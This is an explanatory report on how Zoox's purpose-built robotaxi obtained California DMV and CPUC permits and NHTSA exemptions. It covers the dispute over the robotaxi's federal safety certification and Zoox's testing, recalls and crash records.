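# Zoox's California permits and the state and federal approval of its robotaxi

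## Which agencies must approve a driverless taxi in California?

Zoox is an American company that develops driverless taxis. It is based in Foster City, south of San Francisco, and Amazon has owned it since 2020. Zoox does much of its testing with Toyota Highlanders, ordinary sport utility vehicles fitted with its own sensors and software. These keep their steering wheel and pedals so that a trained person (the safety driver) can take over. The vehicle Zoox wants to run as a taxi is its purpose-built robotaxi, a small electric carriage in which passengers sit facing each other. It has no steering wheel, pedals or driver's seat, which matters legally because some federal rules were written for cars with a human driver.

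Three agencies regulate driverless taxis in California. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicle design and equipment. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether an autonomous vehicle may operate on the state's public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in the vehicle and whether it may charge them. One agency's approval cannot replace another's. The DMV's current testing rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, state that the department's permit "does not replace any other license or permit requirement".

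Before driverless testing or deployment, a manufacturer must notify local authorities in writing of the roads, days and hours it will use, but it does not need approval from cities or counties. San Diego's transit agency objected in 2026, when Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, applied to expand its service, because it wanted local governments to have a say. California Public Utilities Commission staff answered in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that local control was a question for a general rulemaking, and whether the vehicles drive safely was one for the DMV.

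### What federal law leaves to the state

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 divides authority between NHTSA and California, particularly through its preemption clause, 49 U.S.C. 30103(b). Where a federal safety standard is in effect, a state may keep or adopt its own standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance only if it is identical to the federal one. The state may enforce that identical standard. A government may also set a higher standard for vehicles it buys for its own use. California therefore cannot set a different braking standard for robotaxis where a federal one already applies, and it cannot exempt a vehicle from the federal standard because only NHTSA can do that.

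This leaves states with considerable authority. They have always handled driver licensing, registration, insurance and traffic law, which are not vehicle performance standards. The clause also has no force where no federal standard exists, and the largest such gap for automated driving is that NHTSA has no standard for how well the software must drive. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the first one. Until a standard exists, the clause gives a company little basis for refusing to show the DMV that its software drives safely. NHTSA says it wants a single national standard instead of a patchwork, so California's authority here may shrink.

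Even when the clause does not cover a state rule, courts can find that the rule obstructs federal policy, as the Supreme Court did in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a case about airbags.

The DMV has been careful about the boundary between its authority and NHTSA's. When it rewrote its rules in 2025 and 2026, its draft included requirements for a system that would let emergency workers override a vehicle and move it by hand. Makers of purpose-built vehicles objected that theirs had no manual controls, and commenters argued that equipment mandates were NHTSA's responsibility. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department responded by limiting the requirement to vehicles that have an override system. The DMV also cut back a requirement for an indicator light in the cabin, this time stating explicitly that equipment and design mandates fall under NHTSA's authority.

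### Self-certification and the two exemptions

Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), and NHTSA does not approve designs before they go on sale. Title 13, § 228.00 of the California Code of Regulations summarizes the federal rule: nobody may sell a vehicle for use on public roads unless the manufacturer has certified it or holds an exemption from NHTSA.

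Federal law forbids a manufacturer to issue a certificate if, using reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate is materially false or misleading. After certification, NHTSA can test vehicles, demand information, open investigations and order recalls. This works well enough for conventional cars because manufacturers and the agency rarely disagree about what a standard means. But the maker of an unconventional car may decide that a standard written for vehicles with a driver does not apply to one without, and that interpretation stands until NHTSA challenges it, as the agency later did with Zoox.

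A company whose vehicle does not meet the standards needs an exemption. *Zoox* (2026), NHTSA's notice about Zoox's application, states that manufacturers generally may not sell a noncompliant vehicle or introduce it into interstate commerce. Two of the exceptions to this ban matter for robotaxis.

The first is the demonstration exemption, under 49 U.S.C. 30114(a). NHTSA may exempt vehicles for research, demonstrations, training and a few similar purposes, on whatever terms it finds necessary. The section does not limit the number of vehicles or require the agency to ask for public comment, which makes this the quicker route. NHTSA handles these exemptions for automated vehicles through its Automated Vehicle Exemption Program, which it has expanded to cover vehicles built in the United States. The terms can be narrow, though, and Zoox's exemption barred the company from charging fares.

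A commercial exemption, under 49 U.S.C. 30113 and the Part 555 regulations, takes more work. The applicant must meet one of four statutory grounds, and NHTSA must also find that the exemption serves the public interest and the aims of the Safety Act. The agency publishes the application and takes comments before it decides. Zoox applied in August 2025 for exemption from parts of eight standards, on the ground that compliance would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. The brake standard, for example, requires a brake pedal, and the robotaxi has none. Zoox asked for up to 2,500 vehicles a year over two years, the most the statute permits on that ground, and NHTSA has since granted the request. At the same time, the agency announced a rule that lets it extend such exemptions to vehicles built before the grant.

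Both kinds of exemption address only whether the vehicle may lawfully be on the road despite its design. Neither is a permit to operate in California.

### The state permits in order

The DMV issues three permits to the manufacturer. The CPUC issues its own permits to the company that carries the passengers. It regulates that company as a charter-party carrier, a legal category that also covers limousines. The manufacturer and the carrier are often the same firm.

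| Permit | Who may ride | Safety driver? | Fares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV drivered testing | Company staff; members of the public, if the ride is free | Yes | No |
| DMV driverless testing | Company staff; members of the public, if the ride is free | No | No |
| DMV deployment | The public | Only if the vehicle needs one | A matter for the CPUC |
| CPUC drivered pilot | The public | Yes | No |
| CPUC driverless pilot | The public | No | No |
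| CPUC drivered deployment | The public | Yes | Yes |
| CPUC driverless deployment | The public | No | Yes |

To offer the public free rides in test vehicles, a company needs a DMV testing permit and the matching CPUC pilot permit. To charge for autonomous rides, it needs a deployment permit from each agency.

A company must complete the DMV's phases in order. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each phase for light vehicles. A manufacturer first drives that distance in autonomous mode with a safety driver aboard. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must then drive another 50,000 miles under the driverless permit before it can apply to deploy. The manufacturer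 must also carry $5 million in insurance or an equivalent while testing, and describe its "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

Zoox's purpose-built robotaxi cannot run under a drivered permit, the first step, because it has no driver's seat. The DMV defines a test driver as someone in the driver's seat, and a driver's seat as a position from which a person can do the driving. Zoox therefore has to log its miles with a safety driver in other cars, such as the Highlanders. Adding a new make or model to an existing driverless permit requires a further application, backed by 25,000 autonomous miles of drivered testing.

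The ban on fares during testing is older than the 2026 rules. An earlier version of the California DMV's *Article 3.7* let members of the public ride in test vehicles as long as nobody paid and the manufacturer received no compensation.

The CPUC created its pilot programs in a 2018 decision and its deployment programs in a 2020 decision, which it amended in 2021. It leaves the regulation of driving to the DMV and focuses on passengers. An applicant for driverless deployment must hold the DMV's deployment permit, maintain insurance and submit a passenger safety plan. The plan covers, among other things, how riders identify the right car, how they reach a person during the trip, how the company responds to a hostile person in or around the vehicle, and how all of this works for passengers with disabilities. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes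 that the DMV's new regulations did not change the CPUC's requirements.

Getting approval from two state agencies in sequence takes time. Waymo applied to the CPUC for its first driverless deployment authority in December 2022 and received it in August 2023. Later changes can also be slow. The DMV approved a larger service area and a new vehicle for Waymo on November 21, 2025, but the CPUC didn't approve Waymo's revised safety plan until August 14, 2026, almost nine months later. Waymo took two months of that time to file the plan, in January, and CPUC staff asked for more information in May.

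### What the DMV requires about federal standards

The DMV opened the proposal for its current rules to comment in April 2025, revised the text in December 2025 and January 2026, and announced the adopted version on April 28, 2026. Article 3.7 of Title 13 of the California Code of Regulations governs testing, and Article 3.8 governs deployment. The rules' federal compliance requirements differ between the two stages.

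The DMV does not make federal compliance a condition of the permit for testing with a driver, and it does not ask the manufacturer to certify compliance. The federal ban on noncompliant vehicles still applies.

To test driverless vehicles in California, a manufacturer must certify under section 227.42(f)(5) that they comply with all required Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) and the equipment division of the California Vehicle Code, unless it is exempt from these requirements under 49 U.S.C. § 30112(b)(10). An exempt manufacturer must describe how the vehicle materially deviates from the standards, provide the exemption issued by NHTSA, and give police a copy on request. The manufacturer must submit the certification with its original application, with a renewal, and with a change to the permit's operating conditions.

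The DMV's cross-reference to paragraph (b)(10) is odd because the department asks for a copy of an exemption, and NHTSA issues no individual exemptions under that paragraph. Congress added the paragraph in 2015 for established carmakers. It lets a company that had already distributed certified vehicles in the United States test noncompliant ones on the road if it agrees not to sell them afterwards. Zoox had brought no cars to market by 2015, so it does not qualify, and its demonstration exemption falls under section 30114 instead. When the DMV amended this clause, it said the change clarified that the manufacturer must provide evidence from NHTSA regarding an exemption. That suggests the department meant to accept any exemption NHTSA had granted, which is probably the sensible reading, though the citation does not literally cover it.

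The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the manufacturer to certify that its vehicles comply with all applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and the state equipment code, or to provide "evidence of an exemption that has been approved by" NHTSA (section 228.08(a)(10)). Section 228.08(b)(3) repeats the federal requirement, with the same exemption option, for vehicles without manual controls such as a steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator pedal. Section 228.08(a)(11) also requires the manufacturer to certify that its autonomous technology does not make any federally required safety feature inoperative, which matters most for converted cars like the Highlander.

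The choice between certifying compliance and showing an exemption predates 2026. The California DMV's marked-up copy of the article shows that the general compliance clause moved from paragraph (7) to paragraph (10). The definition of deployment did change. It used to depend on use by the public, sale, lease or transport for a fee, and it now covers any operation on public roads outside an authorized testing program.

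The deployment clauses do not specify which kind of NHTSA exemption qualifies. Their wording might allow a demonstration exemption, although one that bars fares would be of little use to a company that wants to charge passengers. The DMV relies on the manufacturer's certification or NHTSA's exemption and does not test vehicles against the federal standards itself. The compliance clauses set out no procedure for cases in which NHTSA doubts a manufacturer's certification.

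## What has the DMV let Zoox test, and how did the Foster City shuttle run?

Zoox obtained its DMV permits in the usual order. It received a permit to test with a driver in March 2016 and a permit to test without one in September 2020. The most important change came in February 2023, when the DMV amended the driverless permit to let Zoox put its purpose-built robotaxi on public roads. By November 2026, Zoox also held a deployment permit.

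### The first two testing permits

Chew (2016), in *This Startup Is the Latest to Enter the Self-Driving Race*, reported that Zoox, then a startup planning a service like Uber's, was the 12th company to get California's permission to test self-driving vehicles. The California DMV (2026) lets holders of this type of permit, a drivered permit, test on any public road in the state. Zoox's test cars have driven in San Francisco with safety drivers since 2017, according to The Robot Report. VentureBeat (2020) reported that Zoox's 58 test vehicles drove 67,015 miles autonomously in 2019.

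The driverless permit of September 2020 was much narrower. Automotive Fleet's *Calif. Issues Zoox Permit to Test Driverless Cars without Humans* (2020) reported that it covered two vehicles in a designated part of Foster City. They could drive in fair weather, including light rain and fog, on streets with speed limits of up to 45 mph. VentureBeat reported "at least two" vehicles, but Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox Gets Green Light for Robotaxi Tests in California*, citing the DMV's statement, also gave the number as two. Zoox was the fourth company to hold such a permit, after Waymo, Nuro and AutoX. About 60 companies could then test with a safety driver.

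To get the driverless permit, a company first had to test its vehicles in conditions that simulated the area where it planned to drive (Spencer, 2020, *Zoox tests unmanned AVs in California*). Once on the road, it had to report any collision to the DMV within 10 days.

The two vehicles were almost certainly converted Toyota Highlanders. Zoox's test fleet in 2020 consisted of Highlanders, and the company did not unveil its robotaxi until that December. The DMV also had to amend the permit in 2023 before the robotaxi could use public roads, which would have been unnecessary if the original permit had covered it. So the 2020 permit let Zoox test its software without a safety driver, but not in the robotaxi.

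### The Foster City shuttle

Because the robotaxi has no seat for a safety driver, Zoox first tested it on private roads, according to the company announcement in Coastside Buzz's *The Future on the Coastside* (2023). Popular Science's *An autonomous EV with no steering wheel is hitting the road* adds that some of these roads were semi-private. Zoox had also driven more than a million miles with safety drivers by then, Fortune (2023) reported. Those miles provided evidence about the sensors and software but could not show how the robotaxi itself would steer and brake in traffic, so that evidence had to come from the private-road tests. Zoox had also certified by then that the vehicle met the federal safety standards, a claim NHTSA later disputed.

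The DMV approved the robotaxi in February 2023. Zoox could run it only in a limited area of Foster City, at no more than 40 mph, in daylight on Saturdays and Sundays, and not in bad weather. The first run took place on Saturday, February 11. Zoox announced the run two days later and called it the first time a purpose-built robotaxi without manual controls had carried passengers on open public roads.

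The route ran one mile each way between Zoox's two main office buildings. According to a Zoox fact sheet, the vehicle could carry four riders at up to 35 mph and had to handle left and right turns, traffic lights, cyclists, pedestrians and other vehicles. The DMV's limit was 40 mph, so the lower figure probably reflects the route or Zoox's own caution, although IoT World Today's *Amazon's Robotaxi Being Tested on Public Roads* described it as a condition of the permit. Zoox did not disclose how many vehicles it would use.

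Jesse Levinson, Zoox's co-founder and chief technology officer, wrote on Reddit that the robotaxi had driven the two-mile loop dozens of times with passengers and had never got stuck or paused. He said the situations it handled included crossing traffic without a protected signal. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because it is an executive's account of the first few days on a short route that the company knew well.

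Fortune reported that regular service for staff would start later, with full-time employees able to ride between the offices during business hours from that spring. A permit limited to weekends could not cover this, so the plan depended on the DMV extending the hours. The San Mateo Daily Journal later described robotaxis taking employees along several blocks of public road throughout the day, which suggests that the DMV extended the hours fairly soon, though the exact date is unclear.

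Zoox did not need permission from the CPUC for the shuttle, apparently because it was moving its own employees between its own buildings. The CPUC regulates companies that carry passengers for hire, as KQED noted in its coverage of an earlier Zoox permit. Even free public rides need a CPUC pilot permit, so the lack of a fare alone would not have exempted Zoox. Inside Autonomous Vehicles reported Zoox's statement that the shuttle would serve only full-time employees at first, and that a wider service would follow as the company secured "additional government clearances".

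### Wider areas, longer hours and deployment

By March 2025 the DMV had lifted most of the limits on when the vehicles could run and had allowed them in a second city. The table compares the earlier terms with the March 2025 terms, which come from a list published by the California DMV (2025).

| Date | Area for driverless tests | Speed limit | Hours and weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Part of Foster City | Streets of up to 45 mph | Fair weather, including light rain and fog |
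| February 2023 (robotaxi) | Limited area of Foster City | 40 mph | Weekends in daylight; no bad weather |
| March 2025 | Foster City; part of South of Market, San Francisco | 40 mph in Foster City; 45 mph in San Francisco | All hours; clear conditions, light rain and fog |

The DMV identified the small San Francisco area by Mission, 5th, Brannan and 15th streets. Zoox had begun driving the robotaxi there in November 2024, again with only employees as passengers. The Robot Report called San Francisco the company's third city for the vehicle, after Foster City and Las Vegas.

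Unlike the 2020 permit, the 2025 list does not cap the number of vehicles. A recall that Zoox filed in December 2025 covered 332 vehicles, which gives some idea of how much the fleet had grown. That number includes both robotaxis and test cars, some of them outside California.

Zoox's San Francisco service later outgrew the 2025 boundaries. In March 2026 the company announced an expansion that would reach from the Marina to Noe Valley and along the Embarcadero to Mission Bay and the Dogpatch, ABC7 News reported in *Zoox is expanding to more neighborhoods in San Francisco. Here's where* (2026). Employees would ride first. Zoox may not run driverless cars outside the area on its DMV permit, so the DMV must have enlarged that area before the robotaxis entered those neighborhoods.

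On November 5, 2026, the DMV listed Zoox under deployment as well as driverless testing. In March 2025, only Mercedes-Benz, Nuro and Waymo had permission to deploy. The list gives no date for Zoox's approval. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026) reported that NHTSA had granted the commercial exemption at the end of July. The DMV probably approved the robotaxi for deployment after that, because its deployment rules require federal compliance.

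Zoox expanded next to Los Angeles, where it had operated its test fleet since spring 2025 under its statewide drivered permit. *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026) reported that the company began driving the robotaxi in Santa Monica in November 2026 and limited the first rides to employees and their families and friends. These rides required a driverless permit. By then Zoox held two that could have covered them, one for testing and one for deployment, and it is unclear which one applies.

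### Mileage, disengagements and collisions

Companies that test autonomous vehicles in California must report their autonomous mileage and disengagements to the DMV every year. A disengagement occurs when the safety driver takes control because of a technology failure or some other concern. The latest reports cover December 2024 through November 2025. The DMV says vehicles with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on the state's public roads in that period.

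Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that analyzed the data, attributed 1,213,646 of those miles to Zoox, about 18 times the company's 2019 figure. Waymo reported 3,346,708 miles and Nuro 157,561. These totals were among the highest, but the three add up to only about half of the 9 million, so Consumer Watchdog may have left out miles driven without a safety driver. If so, most of the Zoox miles it counted came from the Highlanders.

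Consumer Watchdog found that Zoox's disengagement rate improved between 2024 and 2025. This is weak evidence of safety, and even weaker for the robotaxi, which has no safety driver to take over. Even for the Highlanders, the rate depends on how readily the drivers intervene and where the company sends the cars. A company that moves from quiet suburbs to a city center may report more disengagements even if its software is improving.

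Nuro's figures show how hard disengagement rates are to interpret. Nuro recorded 103 disengagements over 210,544 miles in 2024, or one in about 2,040 miles, and 244 over 157,561 miles in 2025, or one in about 650. Worse software, harder routes, a new vehicle or more cautious drivers could each explain the change.

The mileage is also too small to estimate a death rate. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so average human drivers would very likely cover 1.2 million miles without one. Minor crashes are common enough to be informative at lower mileage, but a fair comparison would need human crash rates for the same streets and hours, with minor bumps counted for both Zoox and human drivers.

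Collision reports are more concrete, because a company files one for each crash. They also identify the vehicle, which matters because Zoox's fleet is mixed. For example, Zoox's report to the California DMV on an October 23, 2025 collision concerns a 2019 Toyota Highlander. Counting all of Zoox's reports as robotaxi crashes would therefore overstate the number of robotaxi crashes.

### Crashes, recalls and the DMV's response

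Zoox's recall filings with NHTSA contain some of the most detailed accounts of its failures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a collision in San Francisco on May 8, 2025. An e-scooter rider hit a stopped, empty robotaxi and fell right beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the initial collision. Zoox paused its driverless vehicles in every city while it investigated, and within a week it had found the cause and updated the software.

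Zoox recalled 332 vehicles in December 2025 over a more routine fault. Its vehicles had sometimes crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). The affected software had been on public roads since March 13, in both the robotaxis and the test cars with safety drivers. Zoox's disengagement rate improved in the reporting year that covers most of that period, even though the software had this safety defect.

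In July 2026 Zoox recalled its entire autonomous fleet after a robotaxi drove into a fire scene covered in heavy smoke. *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service Across San Francisco* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the vehicle braked hard, tried to steer away and eventually stopped, and that an employee then guided it remotely as it reversed out. The recall report did not give the location, so it is unclear whether the incident happened under a California permit.

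The DMV is not known to have penalized Zoox after any of these events. The May 2025 pause was the company's own decision. In November 2026 Zoox still had its driverless testing permit and had gained the deployment permit, so any suspension had ended by then. The permit lists would not show a warning, a request for information or a short suspension that had already ended.

In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo, a Zoox competitor, from California's freeways after its cars entered work zones, calling the danger "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo could still drive on city streets. The DMV could presumably also close certain roads to Zoox without revoking its permit.

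## Could California permit a vehicle whose federal compliance was disputed?

California permitted such a vehicle in February 2023, when the DMV let Zoox put its robotaxi on public roads. Zoox had no federal exemption for the robotaxi until August 2025. Until then, it used its own certification that the vehicle met federal standards to satisfy the DMV's rule on federal compliance. NHTSA was investigating that certification for all but the first three weeks of this period.

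### Certification and NHTSA's questions

Zoox told NHTSA in spring 2022 that it would certify the robotaxi, and it attached the certification label on June 30. In a later letter to the agency, Zoox (2022) said it had classified the vehicle as a passenger car and decided which parts of each passenger-car standard applied to its design. It could use NHTSA's published test procedures as written for 20 standards. It made minor changes to the procedures for four more, and for another three it devised its own way of applying the controls, presumably because the vehicle has no pedals.

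Zoox did a good deal of testing, and the dispute that followed was mostly about what the rules required. NHTSA had already published its view, in December 2020, that a manufacturer could not certify a vehicle without a brake pedal to the federal brake standard, FMVSS 135. Zoox objected in a public comment the next month, so it knew the agency disagreed when it certified the robotaxi about a year and a half later.

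On September 6, 2022, NHTSA issued its *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc*, a list of 20 questions that the company had to answer under oath or risk fines of up to $24,423 a day. NHTSA asked who or what the driver was, because federal rules define a driver as the occupant sitting behind the steering control. It also asked about windshield wipers. Zoox had written on Twitter that it did not have the usual problem with rain on the windshield because its vehicle wasn't a car. But it had certified the robotaxi as a passenger car, and the wiper standard requires each vehicle to have a power-driven wiper system.

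### Zoox's legal argument

In its November 7 reply, Zoox argued that the Safety Act defines a safety standard as a minimum level of performance, so anyone applying an old rule to new technology should look to the rule's safety purpose. NHTSA had sometimes done this itself. In 1999 it allowed a hybrid car with start/stop technology that broke the literal wording of FMVSS 102, which covers gear shifts and starters. The agency read the rule as applying only when the driver starts the engine. In 2016 it interpreted the phrase "service brake to be depressed" in FMVSS 114 as allowing a vehicle to apply the brake without a person pressing the pedal.

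NHTSA blacked out the specific answers about brakes and mirrors when it released Zoox's letter, so how the company applied its argument to them must partly be inferred. Zoox presumably reasoned that FMVSS 135 requires a foot control so that the driver can stop the car. On that reasoning, a pedal would add nothing to a robotaxi whose computer applies the brakes directly, and the test should be whether the vehicle stops as well as the standard demands. The 2016 letter helps Zoox here, but the phrase at issue in that case described an action, whereas the brake standard names a part the car must have, and NHTSA had specifically rejected Zoox's reading of it.

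The argument about mirrors is similar. FMVSS 111 requires mirrors so that a driver can see behind the car. The robotaxi's cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) cover every direction, and none of its passengers needs to look back. This is a good reason to think mirrors are pointless in a robotaxi, but a weaker reason to think the law does not require them, because Congress gave NHTSA the power to exempt vehicles that are just as safe without a required feature.

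Zoox also relied on NHTSA's December 2020 notice, in which the agency accepted that a careful manufacturer may certify a vehicle even if NHTSA cannot run its exact test on it. The same notice ruled out certifying a car without a brake pedal. These positions are compatible because a manufacturer may prove by other means that its car stops in time, but may not leave out equipment that the standard requires.

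### What the inspectors found

On March 3, 2023, about three weeks after the employee shuttle began, NHTSA opened an investigation, AQ23001. According to NHTSA's opening summary, *ODI Resume* (2023), the agency wanted to know how far Zoox had relied on its own test procedures or on its own decision that certain standards did not apply.

In 2024 three NHTSA employees visited a Zoox site in Las Vegas with calipers, a ruler, scales and masking tape, according to *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors?* (2025), a Washington Post article carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer. NHTSA's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), records that the agency inspected two robotaxis. In December 2024 NHTSA sent Zoox a report of "apparent noncompliances" with eight standards. It did not publish the report, but the California and Nevada DMVs had copies and released them to the Post.

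The Post's account mentions the brake pedal, mirrors, wipers, defoggers and windshield glass. Zoox later sought exemption from parts of eight standards, very likely the same eight. For the three marked "probably" below, NHTSA's questions to Zoox and the agency's plans to amend the rules suggest what the problem was.

| Standard | Subject | Problem with the robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 103 | Windshield defrosting and defogging | No defogger |
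| FMVSS 104 | Windshield wiping and washing | No wipers |
| FMVSS 108 | Lamps and reflectors | Probably the turn signal control, which normally cancels as the steering wheel turns |
| FMVSS 111 | Rear visibility | No mirrors |
| FMVSS 135 | Brakes | No brake pedal |
| FMVSS 201 | Protection in interior impacts | Probably sun visors |
| FMVSS 205 | Glass | Wrong type of windshield glass |
| FMVSS 208 | Crash protection | Probably warning labels |

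The missing steering wheel was not itself a violation, because NHTSA had amended its occupant protection standards in March 2022 to allow for vehicles without manual controls. But the agency warned in the same rule that other standards would probably have to change before a company could build and sell a vehicle driven only by software without an exemption. Three months later, Zoox certified that its robotaxi met federal safety standards.

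Most of the inspectors' findings concerned equipment for a human driver, but the windshield glass matters to passengers whoever is driving. In March 2025, Michael Brooks, executive director of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, called the glass problem "a big screwup" and wondered what other problems crash tests might reveal. Zoox's public defense did not address the glass. The company said its discussions with NHTSA were about mirrors, wipers, a defroster and a brake pedal, which make sense only in a vehicle a human can drive. NHTSA later found the robotaxi as safe overall as a compliant vehicle and exempted it from part of the glass standard.

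### Was the DMV right to keep the permit in force?

In a Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Matthew Wansley, a professor at Cardozo School of Law in New York, said he did not see how the DMV could let Zoox go on testing "without some document from NHTSA that exempts Zoox from compliance". The DMV said it was aware of the ongoing federal review and referred other questions to NHTSA and Zoox. Nevada's DMV had taken no action on the report either.

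The DMV had a defensible case on the wording of its rule, which accepts either a manufacturer's certification or an exemption. Zoox had certified its vehicle and stood by that position. NHTSA had recorded apparent violations but had not made a final decision. If the DMV had suspended the permit in March 2025, it would have acted on findings that NHTSA might still have dropped.

Still, uncertainty about the vehicle's compliance is a weak answer to Wansley. A certification rule gives little protection if the certificate counts just as much after federal inspectors have found eight apparent violations. The DMV could see without a final ruling that the robotaxi had no brake pedal, and NHTSA's view of cars without one had been public since 2020. States may enforce standards identical to the federal ones, so the DMV probably had the authority to press Zoox. It could at least have asked the company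 to apply for an exemption, which Zoox did three months later. The DMV did not publicly say that it had asked.

Phil Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, described Zoox's strategy as to "get on the road and ask forgiveness later" and thought the inspection report proved that the company was willing to bend the rules. NHTSA called Zoox an outlier for certifying its vehicles instead of seeking an exemption. The order of events supports Koopman, but Zoox did not hide what it was doing. It told NHTSA beforehand and invited the agency's staff to Foster City. Its alternatives in 2022 were also poor. NHTSA had never granted a commercial exemption to an autonomous passenger vehicle. When the agency announced Zoox's demonstration exemption, it acknowledged that until April 2025 it had offered these only to imported automated vehicles. Zoox builds its robotaxi in the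 United States, so it did not qualify.

### Legal compliance and safe driving

Whether the robotaxi drives safely is a separate question from whether it complies with federal standards. Wansley pointed out that the inspectors' findings did not necessarily make the vehicle unsafe and had no bearing on how well its software handles traffic. NHTSA made a similar distinction when it granted the commercial exemption in 2026. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too*, the agency noted that, because there is no federal standard for driving software, it has no authority to demand a higher level of safety when it decides on an exemption. In that decision, NHTSA can check whether the robotaxi stops in as short a distance as a car with a pedal, but it has no standard for when the software should brake. The faults behind Zoox's recalls, such as unnecessary lane crossings,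 were in the software, and mirrors or a pedal would not have prevented them.

Most of the disputed equipment could not have helped a computer drive, which makes the DMV's decision look less risky. It also means the DMV can learn little about driving from a certificate or an exemption and has to rely on test and crash evidence. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had just found Waymo's cars far safer than human drivers, according to a headline in Claims Journal, when Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway Safety, told Axios that there is no evidence yet that autonomous vehicles are safe. Her claim is too sweeping for the industry as a whole, but Waymo's results cannot show how safely Zoox's robotaxi drives.

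### The demonstration exemption

Zoox applied for a demonstration exemption on June 5, 2025. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), the company still defended its certification as a good-faith reading of the standards. It suggested that NHTSA could have cleared up the ambiguity by reinterpreting the standards, but recognized that the agency considered an exemption the only option. Zoox expected to keep its robotaxis on public roads while it waited for an answer.

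NHTSA (2025) granted the exemption on August 4 with 28 conditions. The robotaxis could use roads with speed limits of up to 40 mph in Foster City but only 25 mph in San Francisco. The DMV had allowed 45 mph in San Francisco that March, so the lower federal limit applied there. No more than 50 vehicles could run at once until Zoox had reported on a full month of operation and met with NHTSA to discuss it.

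The agency chose to ban fares. Zoox had argued in its application that the statute does not expressly prohibit commercial activity, but it also promised not to collect fares through its app.

Two conditions tied the federal exemption to California's permits. The vehicles had to comply with all state and local laws and hold any permits they needed, so driving without a DMV permit would also have breached the federal terms. Zoox also had to send NHTSA a copy of every periodic safety report it gave a state or local permitting authority, within five business days. No published condition required the company to share its federal reports with the DMV. Those reports included notice of any crash or injury within one business day, and monthly reports of events such as unplanned disengagements and losses of connection lasting more than 15 seconds.

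Complying with some of the operating conditions depended on the software recognizing a hazard. For example, NHTSA prohibited driving in heavy smoke, though it allowed for conditions a vehicle encountered unexpectedly. Zoox issued a recall in July 2026 because its software might not detect heavy smoke.

NHTSA closed its investigation the day it granted the exemption, citing the exemption as its reason. By then the investigation covered 64 vehicles, and the exemption applied to all except certain 2023 models, which Zoox had taken off public roads. The agency made no final ruling on whether the vehicles had met the standards or whether Zoox had used reasonable care in certifying them, but Zoox had to remove or cover every label claiming full compliance. Zoox could then show the DMV the exemption instead of the disputed certificate, but the legal status of its earlier driving in California remained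 undecided.

### The commercial exemption

Zoox applied for a commercial exemption on August 22, 2025. NHTSA (2026) granted it from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028, for parts of the eight standards in the table above. The exemption allows 2,500 vehicles a year, as Zoox had requested. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as the second exemption of this kind for an autonomous vehicle and the first for one that carries passengers.

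The legal basis for an exemption is the overall-safety ground in 49 U.S.C. 30113(b)(3)(B)(iv), which NHTSA applies through 49 CFR 555.6(d). Because this test compares whole vehicles, a vehicle that lacks a required part can still qualify if the rest of its design makes up for it. Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, told Reuters that the robotaxi's systems exceed the performance required of a compliant vehicle, Claims Journal reported. He said the agency still wanted to make sure the driving software works properly.

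Zoox could bring its 105 existing demonstration vehicles into commercial service, according to Axios. NHTSA's new rule on vehicles built before an exemption is granted made this possible. Without it, Zoox would have had to export the vehicles, destroy them or keep them off public roads once the demonstration exemption ended.

NHTSA sets the operating terms through Operational Authorizations, which it can revise as the technology develops without granting a new exemption. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* explains that a manufacturer can start work under an initial authorization and ask for changes later. Zoox must have trained remote assistants available at all times and keep its vehicles out of adverse weather. It must also tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases, and be able to stop the whole fleet if the agency orders it to because of an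 imminent safety risk. Claims Journal adds that the remote operators must be in the United States and that Zoox must publish maps of where its vehicles run. These terms let NHTSA supervise the driving software, even though the agency could not demand a higher standard of driving as a condition of the exemption. NHTSA can also suspend or revoke its permission.

Zoox still needs state permits before it can charge for rides. California could hardly require a brake pedal when NHTSA has exempted Zoox from having one, but the DMV can still refuse or restrict a permit because of how the vehicle drives. The exemption also gives the DMV the evidence its deployment rules require, so Zoox no longer needs to rely on its 2022 certificate.

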